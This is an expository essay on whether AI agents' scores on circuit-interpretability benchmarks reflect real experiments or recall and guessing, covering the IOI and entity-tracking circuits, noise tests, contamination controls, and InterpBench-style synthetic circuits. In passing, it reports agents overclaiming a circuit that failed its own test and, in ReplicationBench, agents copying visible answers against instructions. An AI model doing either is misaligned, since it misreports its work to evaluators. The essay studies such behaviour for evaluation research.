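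There are other explanations, however. In these replication tasks, the agent received the paper's goal and hypothesis with its instructions, so it did not need to remember what it was supposed to find. Agents in the same study also overclaimed when there was no published answer. One agent, asked to find out how models handle unanswerable questions, presented a circuit as important even though removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. The IOI agent may have had the same bias towards positive results.

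### What Claude guessed about entity tracking

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the entity tracking circuit several times. They used nearly the same prompt as for IOI, with a list of boxes and contents ending in "Box Z contains the" as the example. Every time, Claude said that it did not recognize the circuit and could not report the paper's findings. It often then described how such a circuit would have to work, and its descriptions were broadly consistent with the published analysis. The answer they print includes counterparts to most of the roles in the published circuit.

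| Published role | Closest step in Claude's sketch |
|---|---|
| Structure readers gather information about each box | Early heads link each object to its box |
| Position detectors find the earlier mention of the box in question | Heads look back for the earlier mention of "Box Z" |
| Position transmitters pass that position to the value fetchers | None |
| Value fetchers attend to the object and copy it | Late heads attend to "radio is in Box Z" and copy "radio" |

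The three steps Claude got right nearly restate the task, because any system that answers the question has to link objects to boxes, look up the box and output the object. Claude missed the least obvious step in the published analysis, in which the heads find the object by passing along its position in the list.

Other details suggest that Claude was guessing. It placed the early heads in layers 0–3, the middle heads in layers 4–7 and the late heads in layers 8–11. That would suit a 12-layer model like GPT-2 small, but LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, and the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. Claude also listed the IOI circuit as related research. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it still asked how the circuit predicts "the correct indirect object", a phrase left over from the IOI version.

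Claude's denial is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompt included an instruction to acknowledge missing details rather than speculate, which discourages answers based on partial memory. It also didn't mention the paper or LLaMA-7B, and either name might have helped Claude remember.

Recognition also differs from recall. Orhan tested recognition by checking whether a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence from its training than to a similar new one. Most models recognized sentences very accurately after a single training pass, even when the two sentences differed by one word, and recognition declined much less than recall with further training. A backbone that can't list the entity tracking heads might therefore still recognize the right role once the data suggest it. Experimenters with access to the model's probabilities could test for this by comparing the probability of a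 true statement, such as "head 9.9 is a name mover", with that of the same statement about other heads.

### Why guesses are often right

Haklay and colleagues point out that the literature documents only a small set of well-established behaviours, so an agent has few plausible roles to choose from. In five of the six tasks, one group of heads attends to the answer and copies it to the output. The papers call these heads name movers (in both IOI circuits), letter movers, mover heads and value fetchers. An agent that gave this description for every component in all six tasks would match 62 of the 143 entries in the answer keys, or 43%.

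Circuits for different tasks can share mechanisms as well as names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-2 handles the coloured-objects task in largely the same steps as IOI, using about 78% of the same most important heads. The inhibition step from IOI was mostly inactive on coloured objects, and intervening to make it work as it does in IOI raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which circuits such as induction heads also recur across models of different kinds and sizes. Someone who knows the IOI circuit well therefore has a good idea of what to expect in another circuit.

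### How well simple rules would score

Before running any experiments, the agent has its component's type (head or MLP layer), its layer and the token position to study. The table shows how many entries simple rules could get right in each answer key using only this information. The rule in the middle column gives every component the role of the largest group.

| Task | Largest group's role for everything | Rule using type, position or layer |
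|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 4 of 18 (22%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 4 of 14 (29%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Greater-than | 8 of 12 (67%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Acronyms | 4 of 8 (50%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Coloured objects | 11 of 27 (41%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |
| Entity tracking | 40 of 64 (63%) | 48 of 64 (75%) |

For greater-than, the rule is simply to separate attention heads from MLP layers. The description of each group is easy to guess too. Only heads can move information between positions, so presumably they fetch the starting year and the MLP layers do the comparison.

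The IOI rule combines the token position with the three layer ranges from Claude's entity tracking sketch:

- At "went", every head is a previous token head.
- At the second "John", heads in layers 0–3 are duplicate token heads and later ones are induction heads.
- At "to", heads in layers 4–7 are S-inhibition heads and heads in layers 8–11 are name movers.

The order of the heads across layers follows from their roles. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, so they have to come before them. Induction heads depend on previous token heads in an earlier layer, while duplicate token heads don't depend on other heads and can appear in the first layer.

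This rule requires knowing the roles in the IOI circuit but not any head's index. It does almost as well as Claude's recited list on GPT-2 small, and on Pythia-160M it gets 11 heads right, compared with 1 for the GPT-2 small indices. Asking a model for head indices would not reveal this kind of knowledge.

The rules for acronyms and coloured objects work the same way and again divide the layers into thirds. For acronyms, heads at the words pass information from one word to the next. At the acronym's letters, heads in the middle third pass on information about the words, and heads in the last third copy the letter. For coloured objects, heads at the second mention of the object detect the repetition. At the end of the prompt, heads up to layer 15 identify the object in question, and later heads copy its colour. The rule for entity tracking is cruder. It labels heads in the first half of the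 model as position detectors and the rest as value fetchers.

We wrote these rules with hindsight, since they use the published roles and we could check which divisions worked. A model guessing blind would probably do worse. But the table shows that type, position and layer predict most of what the answer keys contain, so a model can score high without evidence about what any individual component does.

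In entity tracking, a guess can score higher than an honest analysis. Haklay and colleagues tested each of the 40 value fetchers on 500 examples. By their figures, only 12 gave the correct object the most attention in at least half of the examples. Head 14.13 did so in 2%, so an agent that reported its measurements of that head might lose a point it would have gained by guessing.

Guessing works less well on components that do something unexpected. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that induction heads, which normally help a model continue a repeated sequence, signal a repeated name in the IOI circuit. They also found heads that reliably work against the right answer, which would be hard to predict from the task. The IOI rule mislabels both negative name movers in GPT-2 small, and all three of its mistakes in Pythia are heads that lower the scores of names. These are also the heads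 missing from Claude's printed list. Correctly describing one of them is therefore better evidence that the agent used its experiments than correctly describing a name mover, at least for a backbone that can't recite them. The two IOI keys contain only five such heads in total, too few for a reliable separate score.

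## How much of a score comes from recall

The closed-book probe showed that Claude Opus 4.1 could recite most of the IOI circuit, but it did not show how much of the agent's score came from that knowledge.

### The size of the inflation

Suppose an agent answers a share $m$ of the components from memory and derives the rest. If $r$ is the accuracy of its memory and $d$ the accuracy of its derivations, its score is

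$$S = m\,r + (1 - m)\,d$$

Without memory it would have to derive everything and would score $d$. The inflation is therefore

$$S - d = m\,(r - d)$$

The simpler formula given earlier assumed that every remembered answer was right, and used $r$ for the share of components recalled. Here $r$ can be less than 1, and that makes a difference. All four of these imaginary agents score 0.75:

| Agent | $m$ | $r$ | $d$ | $S$ | Inflation |
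|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.75 | +0.60 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.15 |

On an unstudied circuit of the same difficulty, agent C would score 0.15 and agent D would score 0.9. Nobody could predict these scores from $S$, because $S$ is one number that depends on three unknowns. Agent D would also have scored higher on the known circuit if it had never read the paper, because its memory is less accurate than its experiments.

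The recited lists give rough estimates of realistic values for $m$ and $r$. GPT-5 gave a role to 8 of the 18 IOI heads in the answer key and got 6 right, so an agent that always relied on this list would have $m = 0.44$ and $r = 0.75$. Recall would raise its score if its derivations were less than 75% accurate and lower it if they were more accurate. Claude gave 16 heads their correct roles, so an agent that always relied on Claude's list would have $m = 0.89$ and $r = 1$. If it could derive half the roles, the inflation would be 0.44. These values of $m$ are probably too high for the real agent, which may not connect the task to the list it remembers.

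The formula also assumes that remembered components are as easy to derive as the others, but they may be easier. Name movers, for example, appear in every account of the IOI circuit, and the first measurements on head 9.9, which is a name mover, were almost enough to identify its role. Suppose an agent remembers half the components perfectly, would have derived 80% of those anyway, and derives 40% of the rest. It scores 0.7, but would score 0.6 without memory. Memory therefore inflates the score by 0.1, whereas the formula with $d = 0.4$ gives 0.3.

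Informed guessing has no separate term here. For forecasting scores on new circuits, guesses belong with $d$, since an agent can guess on those too. In practice, though, many experiments that isolate memory also let the agent score by guessing.

### Adding noise to the results

Haklay and colleagues tried to separate memory from reasoning by gradually corrupting the experimental results on IOI. If Claude were not using those results, its score should hardly change.

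For each tool, they made a scrambled copy of the output by randomly permuting its numbers. In an attention pattern, this reassigns the weights to random tokens in the sentence. In the logit lens, it reassigns the probabilities to random entries in the vocabulary, and in activation patching it shuffles the changes in each token's probability. The system then received a mixture:

$$(1 - \alpha)\cdot \text{original result} + \alpha \cdot \text{permuted result}$$

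At $\alpha = 0$ the results are unchanged, and at $\alpha = 1$ they are entirely scrambled. Haklay and colleagues ran both the agent and the one-shot baseline at seven values of $\alpha$ (0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1). They repeated each run with three random seeds, which changed both the example sentences and the permutations. They measured component functionality accuracy, averaged over the circuit.

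Both systems lost little accuracy at the lower noise levels and a great deal above 0.7, with similar trends for all three seeds. The paper plots the accuracies but does not give exact figures. Haklay and colleagues conclude that memorization cannot fully explain the systems' behavior, and this seems right, because a system that recited the IOI paper would have kept its score at $\alpha = 1$. The result also counts against pure guessing from layer and token position, because the noise left both visible.

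The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Haklay and colleagues propose that Claude either filled the gaps from memory or could still find the pattern under the noise. A worked example suggests that the second explanation is quite plausible.

Take a head that puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John, and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over the remaining 13 tokens, about 0.015 each. Suppose the permutation moves the 0.8 to "store". At $\alpha = 0.6$, the agent sees

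- $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.015 = 0.33$ on "Mary"
- $0.4 \times 0.015 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.49$ on "store".

An agent that saw only this sentence would conclude that the head attends to "store". But the agent starts with ten sentences. If each has its own permutation, the false peak moves between sentences, while the right name gets at least 0.33 in every one. A wrong token can average higher than the right name only if the false peak lands on it at least seven more times than on the right name. In general, the number of extra landings must exceed $10(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which falls quickly as the noise increases.

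| $\alpha$ | Weight on right name, one sentence | False peak, one sentence | Chance that a wrong token averages more than the right name over ten sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.49 | Under 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.56 | Under 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.64 | About 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.72 | About 60% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.80 | About 85% |

A system with no memory that simply averaged the attention weights would therefore be nearly unaffected up to $\alpha = 0.7$ and get much worse after that. Haklay and colleagues report roughly this curve. The calculation greatly simplifies their experiment, since it covers one tool and one kind of head and treats the ten sentences as having the same layout. Claude also doesn't literally compute averages. Some of the real evidence was probably more robust to scrambling than the calculation assumes. When a head strongly promotes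 the right name, scrambling the logit lens moves the top probability to a random one of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so the right name should still rank second at $\alpha = 0.9$.

We would expect the flat part from an agent that derives everything, but also from one that uses its memory whenever the results look compatible with it. Clean IOI results agree with the published roles, so they can't show whether the agent relied on derivation or memory.

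The steep part doesn't settle this either, because heavily scrambled results both deprive the agent of evidence and mislead it. Claude's instructions are to base its conclusions on the results, so it may drop a correct memory when the data contradict it. If so, $m$ may shrink as $\alpha$ grows, and we can't infer much about $m$ at $\alpha = 0$ from the score at $\alpha = 1$. The experiment doesn't show how much memory helps when the evidence is clean, as it is when agents are normally scored.

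Haklay and colleagues ran the noise experiment only on IOI. Running it at the same noise levels on entity tracking, where Claude reported no knowledge of the circuit, would give some evidence of how much recall contributes to the IOI score. If recall raises that score, accuracy on IOI should stay high at noise levels where accuracy on entity tracking has already fallen. The comparison would be imperfect, because the patterns in one circuit may be easier to see through noise.

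### Taking the evidence away

Haklay and colleagues do not estimate how much recall inflates scores on IOI, and none of the studies discussed below estimates this for any circuit. But those studies use controls that researchers could apply to circuits.

The most direct control is to make the agent answer without doing any experiments. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce numerical results from 20 astrophysics papers, divided into 111 tasks. An agent normally gets the manuscript, the data and tools for running code. For the control, Ye and colleagues took away the code tools and required a best guess on every task. The seven models then got 1.8% to 8.3% right, compared with 14% to 22% under normal conditions.

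Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage is not a concern in their setup. This conclusion is reasonable for GPT-5, which scored at most 2.5% without computation and 18% with it. It is less clear for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which scored about 8% without computation and 16% with it, so about half of its normal score might have come from answers it could give without the data.

Half is a ceiling, though, and the actual inflation is probably lower. Let $g$ be the accuracy of an agent's guesses on components it can't recall. Its score without evidence is

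$$T = m\,r + (1 - m)\,g$$

The inflation $m(r - d)$ is at most $m\,r$, so it is at most $T$ if the agent uses its memory equally in both conditions. It will be smaller if the agent could have derived some of the remembered answers. Ye and colleagues warn that their rates are not a strict upper bound. An agent with tools might, for example, use a vague memory to choose between two results it has computed.

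The difference $S - T$ understates the agent's real ability when $m$ is large, because it equals $(1 - m)(d - g)$. An agent with $m = 0.8$, $d = 0.9$ and $g = 0.4$ gains only 0.1 from its experiments, although it could derive nine roles in ten.

On circuits, this control would give the backbone the prompts, the head's index and the token position, but no measurements, and the judge would score its descriptions as usual. The result would be harder to interpret than in astrophysics. Almost nobody can guess a count of 864,268 stars, one of the answers in ReplicationBench, but a description of a head guessed from its layer and the token position can score well. A second run that kept the layer but hid the head's number would give a rough idea of how well such guesses score.

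Wording strongly affects these controls. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse the data behind 180 published studies. For the 169 studies that yielded a usable estimate, it came within 0.05 of the published effect size (Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation) in 24% and reached the published conclusion in 80%. To check for memorization, they gave the model each paper's reference and main claim without the data, and asked what it knew. It reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.2 of the published value.

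This is good evidence that Claude wasn't reciting effect sizes, but the prompt told it not to guess and to report only what it knew, so the test could have missed half-remembered results. Ye and colleagues required an answer to every question, which also catches those. The memory test is also weaker evidence about the 80% than about the 24%, because a model can agree with a conclusion without remembering the effect size, especially when the prompt states the claim and its direction. Holtdirk and colleagues add that having read a study could help a model write suitable analysis code even if it can't recall the result.

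Component roles are more like conclusions than effect sizes, and Claude's recitation of the IOI heads is a very different result from recalling no effect sizes across 180 studies. A closed-book test on circuits should therefore ask about one head at a time, in the format the agent normally uses, and require an answer. This would also test for partial memories that a model might leave out of a free recitation.

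### What the tools add

Researchers who study interpretability tools use a similar control for a different reason. They want to know whether an agent can learn anything from a tool that it couldn't learn by watching the model's ordinary behaviour.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. One model might decide whether to buy a car based on its colour and horsepower, ignoring the other eight facts in the prompt. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and then predicted the model's decisions in new cases. When the models had not been trained to explain their decisions, agents without a tool were right 75.0% of the time. The best tool, which estimates how strongly each fact influences the decision, raised this to 79.7%. Agents with the logit lens scored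 74.6%.

The ten examples account for the entire 74.6% score, which would look like a success for the logit lens without the baseline. Zhong and colleagues generated the rules at random, so the score can't come from recall. The study therefore also shows that a tool can contribute nothing to a good score even when there is no leakage.

The choice of score can also hide a tool's contribution. The best tool added only 4.7 points to prediction accuracy, but 16.8 points to a score for identifying which facts the rule used, because agents often found the right facts but got the exact thresholds wrong. Experiments on circuits might similarly improve an agent's account of when a head is active without changing which published role the judge picks.

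Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. If $A_0$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve without the tool's output and $A_1$ the best with it, then

$$0 \le A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{I/2}$$

where $I$ is the amount of information the output gives about the answer, beyond what the agent already has. They apply this to predicting a model's decisions, but the reasoning carries over to roles. If a backbone already knows the published role of head 9.9 for certain, $I$ is zero for that question, and even perfect experiments can't improve its answer. This may be one reason why extra experiments don't clearly raise scores on IOI. On a famous circuit, comparing two agents' scores could therefore be a poor way to find out which one experiments better.

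*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that tools for reading a model's internal activity did not improve predictions of its behaviour. The test used surprising behaviours that language models show in ordinary use. In one, a model misstated the range of a random-number function, apparently because the parameters were named "max" and "min". A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt, such as renaming the parameters, would change the behaviour. It did no better when it could also use any of three such tools. The result was the same for two target models, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

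These tools only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching because an intervention could come close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor had to guess. So the result is not evidence that patching is useless to a circuit agent.

Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four published cases in which researchers used one of the tools to explain a model's behaviour. In each case, Opus could guess the explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Researchers could check for this kind of informed guessing in circuit tests. Before crediting an agent's experiments with a discovery, they could describe the task to a fresh copy of the backbone and see whether it proposes the same role.

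Haklay and colleagues' comparison of the agent with the one-shot system could easily include a baseline without tools. If that baseline scored about as well as the other two, whether by recall or by guessing, scores on that circuit would be useless for judging experimental skill.

### Hiding the answer

The alternative is to keep the evidence but prevent the system from recalling the answer. Testing the system on the same components with and without usable memory would then measure how much recall inflates its score.

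Comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff gives a rough estimate of how much comes from recall. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), a different team from the IOI researchers, made this comparison in *FIRE-Bench* using 30 findings about language models. An agent received the research question and had to design and run its own experiments. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, combines the share of its claims that were correct with the share of the published findings it recovered. Because older tasks might be easier, the comparison is between tasks of the same difficulty level.

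| Backbone | Difficulty | Before cutoff (tasks) | After cutoff (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

The older tasks score higher in three rows and lower in three. The FIRE-Bench paper describes this as no strong sign of contamination, rather than proof that there was none, and the numbers support no stronger conclusion. In the medium row for GPT-5, scores vary so much between tasks that the 21-point difference is less than twice its standard error. With so few tasks, inflation of 10 or even 20 points could easily go unnoticed.

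They also argue that an agent that has read the paper still has to write working code and draw conclusions from its output. But the score depends only on the agent's final conclusions, so an agent could run a poor experiment and report the finding it remembers. The agent that replicated the IOI analysis did something similar when it praised a circuit that had failed its test.

Haklay and colleagues couldn't have made this comparison with their six tasks, because all the analyses came out between 2022 and 2024, before Claude Opus 4.1 did. Newer circuits would make the comparison possible, but a handful of them would leave the same uncertainty as in FIRE-Bench. Two circuits can also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to when they were published.

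Ye and colleagues normally mask the key numbers in the manuscript they give to agents. When they left the numbers in, some agents copied them against instructions, which raised their scores by at least 15 to 20 percentage points. The agents often did this after failing the calculation several times. If agents use memory in the same way, recall would matter most on the components they find hardest to analyse, and it would inflate scores more than a formula with a single value of $d$ suggests.

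However, models don't always copy the results they are shown. Holtdirk and colleagues also told their model not to copy. It recovered 24% of effect sizes when given the full paper, including the results, and 22% when given only the abstract, so seeing the results made little difference.

Neither form of masking removes anything from a model's memory, so experimenters have to disguise the task to keep the model from recognizing it. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, did this with 26 published diagrams of cause and effect. They asked language models which variables cause which, and combined the answers with statistical estimates from data. To prevent recitation, they renamed the variables. For example, "asia", in a well-known diagram about lung disease, became "endemic_travel".

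Claude Opus 4.5 then rated how recognizable each diagram still was, from 0 to 10. Given only the new names, a diagram about crop mildew dropped from 7 to 2, but several famous ones remained easy to identify. One about patient monitoring still scored 9, partly because it has exactly 37 variables, some of them about heart rate. For the best-known diagrams, Claude could match the new names to the old ones.

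Kitson and Constantinou found almost no relation between how recognizable a diagram was and how much combining the two sources improved the score (correlations of 0.14 and 0.18). This is weaker evidence against recall than it seems, because they measured the improvement over whichever source did better on its own. If a language model had memorized a diagram, its own score would rise, and so would the score that the combination had to beat.

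The language models' own scores are more informative. Their answers averaged an F1 of 0.53 on the 11 diagrams rated 7 or higher and 0.60 on the other 15, so there is no sign that recognition helped. But many of the recognizable diagrams are also large, which makes them harder. The answers also came from smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which might not have recognized the diagrams that Opus did.

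Renaming the heads may not be enough to disguise a circuit. An agent that no longer sees the label "9.9" still sees sentences in which one person gives something to another, and these are probably as distinctive as 37 variables about a patient. Experimenters should test the disguise by asking the agent's backbone model to name the published circuit.

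## Benchmarks built from transformers with known algorithms

Famous circuits are hard to disguise, and circuits that nobody has analysed have no known correct explanation to compare an AI system's answer with. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing an algorithm and then building a transformer that carries it out, because they decide in advance what each component does.

AgenticInterpBench, Khan and colleagues' benchmark for circuit explanation, is built from transformers with known algorithms. It uses a programming language, a compiler and a training method that other researchers developed. A simple example is the program frac_prevs, which reads a sequence of tokens and gives, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x".

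### From a program to a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's components can do. A variable in a RASP program is either a sequence, which holds one value for each token, or a selector, which records the positions that each position draws on. Elementwise operations change each value in a sequence separately, as an MLP layer does. Two other operations, "select" and "aggregate", together act like an attention head by moving information between positions. "Select" creates a selector, and "aggregate" averages the values at the positions recorded in it.

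The frac_prevs program has three lines. Here is what they do with the input "x a c x":

| Line of the program | Result | What it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 0, 1 | An MLP layer |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Each position selects itself and all earlier ones | The attention pattern of a head |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | The output of the same head |

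At the last position, the head gives each of the four tokens a weight of 1/4, so it outputs (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into working transformers without any training. Tracr first represents the program as a graph of operations and lists the values each one can produce. It then translates each operation separately into a block of weights. For example, an elementwise operation on tokens becomes an MLP layer that works as a lookup table. Finally, Tracr assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices.

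The compiled frac_prevs model has two layers and a residual stream of 14 numbers per token. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The attention in layer 0 does nothing, because the program has to detect the "x" tokens before it can average anything. The MLP in layer 0 computes is_x, a head in layer 1 computes frac_prevs, and the MLP in layer 1 does nothing.

Compiled models are poor tests because their algorithms, though known exactly, are too easy to find. Most of the weights are zero, and anyone who printed the residual stream would see one number switch on at every "x" token. Lindner and colleagues themselves recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

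To make the models more realistic, they also trained a projection that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The frac_prevs model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but it apparently stored each token's target position in a different form from the original, so the compiler's labels no longer described it exactly. Any method that lets training change the weights runs this risk, so it needs some way to keep the algorithm from changing too.

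### Training a more realistic transformer to keep the circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) did this in *InterpBench* by training a new transformer from scratch and penalizing it whenever its components stopped behaving like those of the compiled model. The resulting circuit is semi-synthetic, meaning that the experimenters fixed its algorithm in advance and then trained it into a transformer. InterpBench contains 86 such models, nearly all of which follow RASP programs.

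The new transformers have up to four heads per layer, so that some heads can be outside the circuit. Each head in the compiled model is paired with a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, and each MLP layer is paired with the MLP layer at the same depth. In frac_prevs, head 1.0 of the compiled model is paired with head 1.2 of the new model.

The training relies on interchange interventions, which work like activation patching. The model runs on one input, the base $b$, but one component $V$ gets the output it would have had on another input, the source $s$. Write $M(b \mid V \leftarrow s)$ for what model $M$ then outputs. Let $C$ be the compiled model, $T$ the transformer in training, $V'$ the partner of $V$, and $y_b$ the correct answer for the base. A function $\ell$ measures how far apart two outputs are. The training minimizes three losses:

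- The interchange loss, $\ell\big(C(b \mid V \leftarrow s),\; T(b \mid V' \leftarrow s)\big)$, requires the same swap to have the same effect in both models.
- The strictness loss, $\ell\big(y_b,\; T(b \mid U \leftarrow s)\big)$, requires a swap in any component $U$ outside the circuit to have no effect.
- The behaviour loss, $\ell\big(y_b,\; T(b)\big)$, requires the right answer when there is no swap.

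For example, an interchange can replace the output of the layer 0 MLP on the base "x a c x" with its output on the source "a a x a". In the compiled model, this changes is_x from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 1, 0, so the final output changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. The new transformer has to make the same change. If another component also detected "x", the output would stay closer to the original and the interchange loss would go up.

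*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced this kind of training without the strictness loss. When Gupta and colleagues trained models that way, components outside the circuit still affected the output, so they added the strictness loss and called the result strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). For most of the collection, they used a later version that swaps a random selection of the outside components at once. This discourages backup components like those in the IOI circuit.

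The method mostly works. In the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues studied most closely, swapping a single component outside the circuit almost never changed the answer. In the worst case, swapping one component of the frac_prevs model changed the answer on 9% of inputs. The weights also look much more like those of an ordinarily trained transformer. In one MLP layer of frac_prevs, the KL divergence between the distribution of its weights and that of a transformer trained in the ordinary way on the same task was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model.

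The answer key is less reliable under other kinds of intervention, however. When Gupta and colleagues set the outputs of components outside the circuit to zero in a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, half of those components changed at least 75% of the answers. Zeroing is a crude method because it puts the model in states it never normally reaches. But the frac_prevs model also lost accuracy when every outside component was replaced with its average output. None of its answers then stayed within 0.05 of the correct fraction, although 84% stayed within 0.25.

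This is probably because SIIT stops components outside the circuit from responding to the input but lets them add a constant, which the rest of the model may come to depend on. The key is therefore reliable about which components process the input, but those components may not be able to do the task alone. An agent that disables components by zeroing them could get results that seem to contradict the key.

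### Adding role labels

Gupta and colleagues designed InterpBench mainly for testing localization, and they say it isn't suited to grading natural-language descriptions. Khan and colleagues added what it lacked for that purpose. They excluded the two IOI tasks because agents might have memorized the circuit, leaving 84 circuits with 163 components in total. Most of the circuits are tiny. The average is 1.94 components, and the largest has 10.

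InterpBench records which variable in the RASP program each trained component computes. Khan and colleagues looked up that variable in the program, wrote a short note on what it does, and gave the component one of five tags.

| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | MLP layer | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier results | MLP layer | 33 |
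| Indicator | Signals whether a token has some property | MLP layer | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarizes several positions, for instance as a count or fraction | Attention head | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

In frac_prevs, the MLP in layer 0 computes is_x, so it is an Indicator, with a note that it detects whether each token is "x". Head 1.2 computes frac_prevs, so it is an Aggregator, with a note that it averages over the positions so far. Writing these labels required no experiments on the network.

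### The HYVE agent

Khan and colleagues also built an agent called HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) and tested it on the benchmark. HYVE gets a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs and a list of the components in the circuit. It doesn't get the program or a description of the task. It studies one component at a time:

1. It plans some measurements, writes code to make them, and summarizes what it observes. It may not intervene on the model at this stage.
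2. It proposes a hypothesis about the component's role.
3. It designs an intervention to test the hypothesis, runs it, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. After a refutation it returns to step 2, for up to three rounds in total.

HYVE receives the five tags only after it has examined all the components. It tags each component, describes it in one sentence, and then describes the whole task.

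With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its backbone, HYVE explained the first component of frac_prevs almost perfectly. It measured the output of the layer 0 MLP for different tokens and found that the output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the outputs for other tokens, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart. It hypothesized that the component detects "x". When it replaced the output at an "x" token with the output from another token, the model's answer moved 97% of the way to what it would be without that "x". The reverse swap had a similar effect, and HYVE tagged the component as an Indicator.

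This is derivation in the sense used here, assuming HYVE would have dropped the hypothesis if the swap had failed. Not every answer from HYVE meets that standard, because if no hypothesis passes within three rounds, HYVE includes the latest one in its final answer as a tentative explanation, which can still earn full marks.

### Scores and grading

Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four backbones.

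| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components with the right tag | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Tags are checked directly against the key, without a judge. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the descriptions, and the lower of their scores counts. A component description gets 0, 0.5 or 1, and a task description is marked right or wrong. Both judges are also among the four backbones being tested, but they ranked the backbones in the same order on task descriptions and in nearly the same order on component descriptions.

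To check the judges, two people scored HYVE's output for 17 components in 10 tasks without knowing which backbone had produced it. Khan and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. For component descriptions, kappa was 0.83 between the two people and 0.76 between people and judges. For tasks, it was 0.96 and 0.80. This high agreement shows that the judges apply the answer key much as people do, but it can't reveal mistakes in the key because everyone graded against the same one.

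One of Khan and colleagues' examples suggests that the answer key may sometimes be wrong about the trained network. An agent correctly described head 1.2 of frac_prevs as computing the running fraction of "x" tokens, but added that it attends mostly to the "x" positions. Khan and colleagues count this as only partly correct because the true pattern is uniform over the positions so far. The program does have that pattern, but SIIT only controls what a head outputs, and Gupta and colleagues point out that it doesn't constrain the head's inner workings. The trained head could have learned a different attention pattern that gives nearly the same fractions. Unless someone measures the pattern, it isn't clear whether the agent was wrong.

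Khan and colleagues also looked at where HYVE goes wrong. On the same 17 components, the three commercial backbones each proposed 16 hypotheses that followed fully from their observations, while Qwen proposed 7. The commercial backbones had more trouble with testing. GPT-5.4's tests targeted the hypothesis best, scoring 1.71 out of 2, but almost half of its code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests scored only 1.24. The two human raters agreed much less about test quality (kappa 0.37) than about descriptions, so the differences in test scores are less certain.

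### What each stage adds

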